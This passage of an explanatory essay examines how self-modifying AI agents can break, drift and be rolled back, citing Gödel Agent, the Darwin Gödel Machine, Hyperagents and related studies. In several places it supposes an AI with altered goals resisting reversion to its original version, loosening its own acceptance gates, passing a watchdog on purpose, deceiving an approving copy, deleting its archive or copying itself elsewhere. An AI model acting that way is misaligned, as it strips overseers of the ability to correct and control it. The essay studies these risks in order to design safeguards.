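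Four failures in 100 trials are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. This uncertainty matters more the longer an agent keeps changing itself. In the main experiments, each attempt at self-improvement had at most 30 rounds. If the 100 trials also ran for 30 rounds each and the risk per round stayed constant, an agent would have about a 26% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without failing (0.96 raised to the power 1,000/30). That chance would be about 70% if the true rate were 1% per trial, and about 3% if it were 10%.

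The risk would probably change over time. Current models write much more reliable code than GPT-3.5, so they should make fewer simple errors. But they may also attempt larger changes, and an agent that has rewritten its improvement module many times may be harder to rewrite correctly.

Yin and colleagues also removed each of the agent's extra tools in turn and measured its final accuracy on the mathematics problems.

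| Version of the agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 64.2% |
| Without a way to call other language models | 60.4% |
| Without a tool for running code | 57.1% |
| Without a step for thinking before acting | 50.8% |
| Without error handling | 49.4% |

Error handling improved accuracy the most, and having the agent think first helped almost as much. The comparison didn't count crashes, so it doesn't show how many the error handler prevented. Without the error handler, the agent still did much better than its starting method, probably because many of its changes wouldn't have crashed the program.

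### Is it worth changing the improvement module?

People can prevent this kind of failure by writing the agent's improvement module themselves and not letting the agent change it. Yin and colleagues compared Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search, an earlier system that designs agents by a fixed procedure. Both started from simpler methods, and Gödel Agent started by having the language model reason step by step.

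| Test | Step-by-step reasoning | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| General knowledge | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Gödel Agent was clearly better only at mathematics. On the other three tests the difference was at most 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a changeable improvement module. But it suggests that an agent with a fixed module can get most of the gains without the risk of breaking that module.

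The benefit may grow on longer tasks. In a number puzzle called the Game of 24, Gödel Agent improved both its answers and its method of improving itself. It began collecting more detailed error reports, tried several improvements in parallel and removed redundant code. In one run, after six failed attempts to improve a method that relied on the language model, it replaced the method with an ordinary search program and solved every puzzle. But that success came from changing the policy, which a system with a fixed improvement module can also do.

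One compromise is to let an agent rewrite its improvement module but test the new module before it replaces the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine does something similar by rejecting versions that can no longer edit code. Testing the module takes little work compared with fully measuring intelligence, because the module only has to complete a small change and start another round. The test won't catch every fault, since the bakery assistant's faulty updater also passed its trial.

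### Failures without a crash

Yin and colleagues warn that a system could also gradually lose its ability to change itself. As an agent adds to its own code, the code may become more complicated faster than the agent gets better at understanding it. The agent could then still do its job but no longer be able to improve or repair itself. They haven't tested how soon this might happen. An agent could delay it by regularly simplifying its code, but it would have to start while it still understood the code well enough to do so safely.

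An error handler also can't protect the language model that receives its messages. Gödel Agent can't change its model's weights, but Yin and colleagues suggest that later versions could. Removing a single weight from Llama-7B made it write gibberish. If a later version of Gödel Agent damaged its own model that badly, the Python program would keep running. It would prompt the model for the next change, receive gibberish, record an error and prompt the same model for a fix. This loop could continue until someone noticed, because every part of the program except the model would be working as designed. To get out of the loop, the program would need a rule that restores the old weights after a set number of failures, and the model must not be able to change that rule.

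## Can a changed system notice the error and go back?

A rule that restores the old weights after a set number of errors can recover a system whose model writes gibberish, because gibberish makes the program fail. The rule doesn't help if the model has become slightly overconfident or no longer gives weight to the interests of small shops, because the program keeps running normally. The system can undo such a change by itself only if it can detect the fault, its goals still favor correcting it, and it can restore an earlier version.

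### Can a model tell that it has changed?

Language models can describe some of what training has done to them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some models to make risky economic decisions and others to write insecure code, using examples that never described the behaviour. When asked about themselves, the models could still describe it, and one trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure. Models could sometimes also report correctly whether they had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, but by default they couldn't name the trigger.

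A model that can describe its present behaviour may still be unable to detect that the behaviour has changed. For example, it may describe itself as a risk-taker but have no record that it was cautious last week. To detect the change, it needs a copy or a description of its earlier version.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model can detect an alteration as it happens. Lindsey added the pattern for a particular concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. A lasting change to the weights may be even harder to detect, because the model has no unaltered state for comparison.

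Agents do better when they keep records. In *Hyperagents*, some agents built a memory of what each change had done and a program to track their scores. One agent recorded that its latest version had judged 52% of research papers correctly, down from 61% two versions earlier, and had accepted 94% of the papers. It attributed this to over-correction in the version in between. The agent then repaired the newest version with stricter criteria for rejecting papers instead of going back to the earlier, better one.

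The system could find this fault because the scores came from an evaluator it couldn't change. If it had damaged the evaluator too, its tracker would have recorded the wrong scores in the same way.

### When the evaluator is the damaged part

An evaluator can approve damage to itself if the damage affects the standard it uses to judge evaluators, as when the bakery assistant's evaluator began to count missing reports as zero minutes late.

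The assistant can avoid the problem with a test that only compares answers. Before the change, the bakery's owner works out the average lateness for each of twenty past weeks by hand, and a program outside the assistant stores the answers. After the change, that program checks whether the new evaluator gives the same ones. For a week with four deliveries 14 minutes late and six missing reports, the owner's answer is 14 and the faulty evaluator's is 5.6. But if every driver reported in all twenty weeks, the test won't catch this fault. Somebody also has to look into any mismatch, because a better evaluator might give a different answer by allowing for a road closure that the owner forgot.

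An AI that keeps a copy of its old model as a judge should use the same copy for many changes, or return to it regularly. If each version judges only the next one, a fault that one judge misses becomes part of the next judge. However, an old judge may eventually be unable to assess the work of a much more capable version.

### Would it want to go back?

Salib argues that an AI would not undo a harmful change to its own goals, although supporters of testing expect a capable AI to reverse harmful changes. Replying to readers on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, he wrote that an AI with changed goals "would not want to revert to the original" and would protect its new goals.

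He allows that an AI might predict a shift in its values just before it happens and stop improving itself. But he doubts the AI could do this without solving interpretability (working out what a network's weights represent) and closely monitoring the weights that matter.

Salib's reply is most convincing for an AI with a single goal. An AI with several goals may keep one that gives it a reason to go back. Suppose an update makes the bakery assistant indifferent to small shops but leaves its aim of following the owner's instructions intact. It won't restore the old version on its own, but it will if the owner tells it to. This stops working if a later change weakens that aim too.

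Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, predicted that researchers with a shallow understanding of AI would, by default, build one that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes would make it better overall but might shift its values. Eventually it would become smart enough to guarantee the effects of its changes, and it would then keep its current values forever, even if they had drifted. Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to use guarantees from the start, strong enough to hold through a billion changes in a row.

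He gave this forecast in a list of positions that he chose not to argue for. One commenter objected that an AI able to improve some parts of itself may soon run out of improvements, and that people might keep reviewing its code even after machines no longer needed them to. In that case, people could correct some of the drift before the values froze. Today's agents resemble the first stage of the forecast, since they improve by trial and error and their behaviour sometimes becomes less safe. None can guarantee that a change will preserve its values, so nobody has been able to test the second stage.

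An AI that still has its original goals can prepare for their loss. Before a change, it could set up an outside program that restores the old version after a week unless a copy of the old version approves the new one. The new version then can't prevent the restoration unless it alters the program or deceives the copy.

### The utility–learning tension

People can point out a fault that a system has missed, but the system must be able to learn from the correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe how self-modification can damage this ability in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. An agent may accept a change because it raises the agent's utility on the evidence so far, even though it also weakens the conditions that learning depends on. They call this conflict the utility–learning tension.

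In their example, an agent sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial:

w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d xᵈ

The agent may raise the degree d whenever this raises its utility. A higher degree never forces a worse fit to the known data, because the agent can set the new weight to zero. But a polynomial of degree d can classify any d + 1 different points in every possible way, so a higher degree also lets the agent fit meaningless patterns.

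Suppose the bakery assistant uses such a rule to predict from the time of day whether a delivery will be late, and the owner corrects 20 of its predictions. With degree 1, the rule is a single cut-off time, and the 20 corrections greatly narrow down where it should be. With degree 19, the assistant can match any 20 corrections, but its other predictions may be no better than before.

The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can sort in every possible way, which here is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider all the rules that an agent could reach through its own changes. They prove that the agent is guaranteed to learn from enough independent examples, whatever unchanging source they come from, if and only if the VC dimension of this whole collection is finite. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. An agent that uses one fixed rule at a time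 has a VC dimension of zero at every moment, but if it can swap that rule for any other after seeing the data, it can fit anything.

To keep the guarantee, they let an agent accept a change only if it passes two gates:

- The new version's error on separate test data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- All the rules available to the new version belong to a family that the designer fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

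Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth having, and ε allows for chance in the test. Apart from a constant factor, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n), where n is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. If that factor is 1, K is 10 and δ is 5%, about 32,500 test cases bring ε to 0.02. If τ is also 0.02, a new version has to beat the old one by six percentage points in the test. Each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least two points, so an agent that starts with a 30% error and can at best reach 10% can accept no more than ten changes. If K is 1,000, an ε of 0.02 takes about 2.5 million test cases.

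The guarantee disappears if the agent can loosen the gates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent seeking utility may have a reason to loosen them, and that any part guarding the gates would need a guard too. They don't claim to have solved this regress, but they suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside or applying the same capacity limit to every change to the gates.

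An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. The theorem covers every possible source of data, including those that are hardest to learn from. Large neural networks often learn well even though they could memorise their training data.

A later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), applies the idea to human correction. It calls a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any changes the agent is allowed to make, it can still take in a correction and apply it to new cases. An agent could lose this ability without trying to resist correction. It might discard a concept that its tasks don't require, such as consent, and then be unable to understand corrections that involve it. It might adopt a rule for accepting changes that blocks any change that would make it easier to correct. Or it might gradually give corrections less weight.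 If each change cuts that weight by 10%, about 12% of the original weight is left after 20 changes (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). People then need about eight times as many corrections for the same effect, though the agent's ordinary work may look as good as before.

Wang and colleagues' experiment, which they call a toy, provides little support for this. They trained a simple classifier up to a fixed limit and then well past it. Accuracy on ordinary test cases was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both versions the same small set of corrections, which improved results on similar cases by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. The difference is much smaller than the spread in either result (0.39 and 0.33 points), and neither version had changed its own way of learning.

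Their proposed test is more useful. Someone gives a copy of the agent a fixed set of corrections and measures how far it applies them to new cases. For example, the bakery's owner could correct ten plans made by a copy of the assistant to allow more time for unloading at hospitals, then check its plans for other hospitals. Repeating the test after every change would show whether the assistant was becoming harder to correct.

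### How the Darwin Gödel Machine goes back

A system that has noticed a fault and wants to undo it still needs an earlier version to restore. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with a single coding agent, which consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has five steps:

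1. An outside program picks a version from the archive as the parent.
2. A second language model reads the parent's test records and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The outside program tests the new version on coding tasks.
5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

The program picks parents at random but gives each version a weight:

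weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks a version solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. A version that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.50. After nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as the 0.047 for a version that solves 20% of the tasks and has no offspring. The program therefore returns to older and weaker versions even when nothing has gone wrong.

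After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran three variants of the system and tested all of them on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
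| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The variant in the last row could recover from a complete failure by going back to the latest version that could still edit code. But if a change made the agent worse without breaking it, the variant had to build on the worse agent. It hardly improved on SWE-bench and didn't improve at all on Polyglot. A system therefore needs to be able to go back past changes that make it worse, as well as changes that break it.

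Immediately undoing every change that lowered the score would have been a mistake. Two versions in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants eventually outscored every earlier version. The archive could keep the weaker versions and still let the program return to the stronger ones.

Only 51.3% of the new versions in the SWE-bench run, or about 41 of 80, could still edit code. At that rate, an agent that changed itself in place, with nothing outside to restore it, would have less than a 4% chance of still being able to edit code after five changes (0.513⁵). Gödel Agent, which changes itself while running, stopped unexpectedly in only 4% of its trials, but that figure may exclude cases where the agent lost the ability to edit code and kept running. Current models would probably break themselves less often than Claude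 3.5 Sonnet did in the SWE-bench run.

A program outside the agents' reach kept the archive, chose the parents and ran the tests. Going back to an earlier version therefore didn't depend on any agent noticing its own faults or wanting to undo them, and no agent could refuse. The language model's weights were also frozen, so a version with ruined code left the model intact for the others. The results are good evidence for giving a self-modifying agent a protected archive, but hardly any evidence about an AI that looks after its own archive or changes its own weights.

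### Letting the agent rewrite its updater

In *Hyperagents*, where the agent can also rewrite its own updater, Zhang and colleagues again removed the archive, so that each new version replaced the one before. The table shows the median of five runs of 100 rounds each.

| Task | Original agent | With the archive | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.0 |
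| Writing the reward formula that trains a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.116 |

The zeros exaggerate the difference. The original agent scored zero on research papers because it formatted its answers incorrectly, and a run that never fixed the format stayed at zero. The 95% range for the runs without an archive reached 0.560, so at least one of them did much better.

An archive can also preserve a good updater, the part of an agent that writes changes. Zhang and colleagues took updaters from agents that had worked on papers and robots, and used them to improve an agent that graded solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the transferred updaters raised the grading agent's score by 0.620, while the original updater typically produced no gain. Transferring the rest of the agent raised the score by only 0.100. A saved updater can therefore be worth restoring even if the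 parts around it come from another version.

### When one part goes back and the others don't

Restoring one part is less effective when another part has stored the effects of the change. Tallam tested this ratchet problem on an agent that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description included instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured short, decisive answers, then let the agent collect memories of users who wanted speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five difficult work decisions, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information.

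| Self-description and memories | Decisiveness | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Going back to the original description left 68% of the change in place, since (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. Someone who checked only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

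This was a very small experiment, and a second one doesn't settle the matter. In the second, Tallam tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and measured how far the meaning of their answers moved from that of the original ones. After Tallam restored the description, 78–80% of the shift remained. But the "memories" this time were fifty general technical questions with short answers, which Tallam had written in advance, so they contained no experience from the decisive period. The models may have just imitated the style of those short answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at first and 575 after the restoration. Tallam acknowledges that any extra text in the prompt might have a similar effect, and plans a larger study that includes meaningless filler of the same length.

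The obvious remedy is to restore every part to the same date, but this also removes anything useful the system has learned since. If the bakery assistant goes back three months, it loses the addresses of new shops along with its bad habits. It would lose less if an outside program kept a plain log of orders and deliveries. The restored assistant could then draw its own conclusions from the log, including from events that the changed version had not saved.

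### Two stored versions and a watchdog

Engineers have long dealt with simpler versions of this problem. Many phones have room for two copies of their operating system. The phone runs one copy while it updates the other, then restarts from the updated one. If that copy repeatedly fails to start, a small separate program called the bootloader goes back to the old one. Many machines also have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the machine unless the software keeps resetting it. Software stuck in a loop usually fails to reset the timer.

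The watchdog and the bootloader would have got the bakery assistant running again when its updater overwrote itself and kept reopening the same file. The watchdog would have restarted the machine, and the bootloader would have gone back to the old copy when the new one failed. They would have helped less with the updater that installed an empty planner. The bootloader could have restored a version with a working planner, but the assistant had installed the faulty updater weeks earlier, so both stored copies might have contained it.

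A system needs to keep its old versions long enough that, when a fault appears, it still has one from before the fault. Suppose an AI changes itself once a week and discovers a fault 30 days after installing it. It has made four more changes by then, so it needs six versions, counting the current one and the last sound one. If it changes itself every hour, it needs more than 720. For a model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each, these would take up about 39 terabytes, which a company could easily afford. The AI can then find the change that caused the fault by testing the middle version, ruling out the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. This takes about ten tests for 720 versions, provided that the fault stayed in every later version and the test reliably detects it.

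An ordinary watchdog checks only that the program keeps resetting a timer. If Gödel Agent's language model wrote only gibberish, the Python program around it could go on resetting the timer forever. A stricter watchdog would reset only after the system had completed a small task, such as a correct edit to a file, which is roughly what a new version must do to enter the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. This would catch the gibberish, but a system with a faulty evaluator would pass, and one with changed goals could pass on purpose. The watchdog also has to be independent of the system it monitors, or a bad change could switch it off.

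### What a saved version can't undo

Restoring an earlier version of an AI doesn't reverse what the AI has already done. The Darwin Gödel Machine could tolerate breaking about half of its new versions because they ran in a sandbox with time limits and limited network access, and Zhang and colleagues didn't use the resulting agents in real software projects. A working bakery assistant may have sent private data to the wrong customer or lost an important contract before it goes back to an earlier version. An AI with changed goals might also have deleted its archive or copied itself to another machine, where it would keep running after the owner restored the original.

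The restored version may have no record of what the changed version did. Suppose the changed assistant promised a hotel 200 croissants for Saturday, and the owner then restores a version from the week before. The promise isn't in its memory, so the croissants don't arrive. To avoid this, the restored version has to read the outside log before it starts work again.

Designers can reduce the harm by limiting what a new version may do at first. The assistant could hold its payments and emails for a day after each change, while a copy of the old version checks them. Deliveries of fresh bread can't be held that long, so a fault in the delivery plans has to be found before the new planner goes into use.
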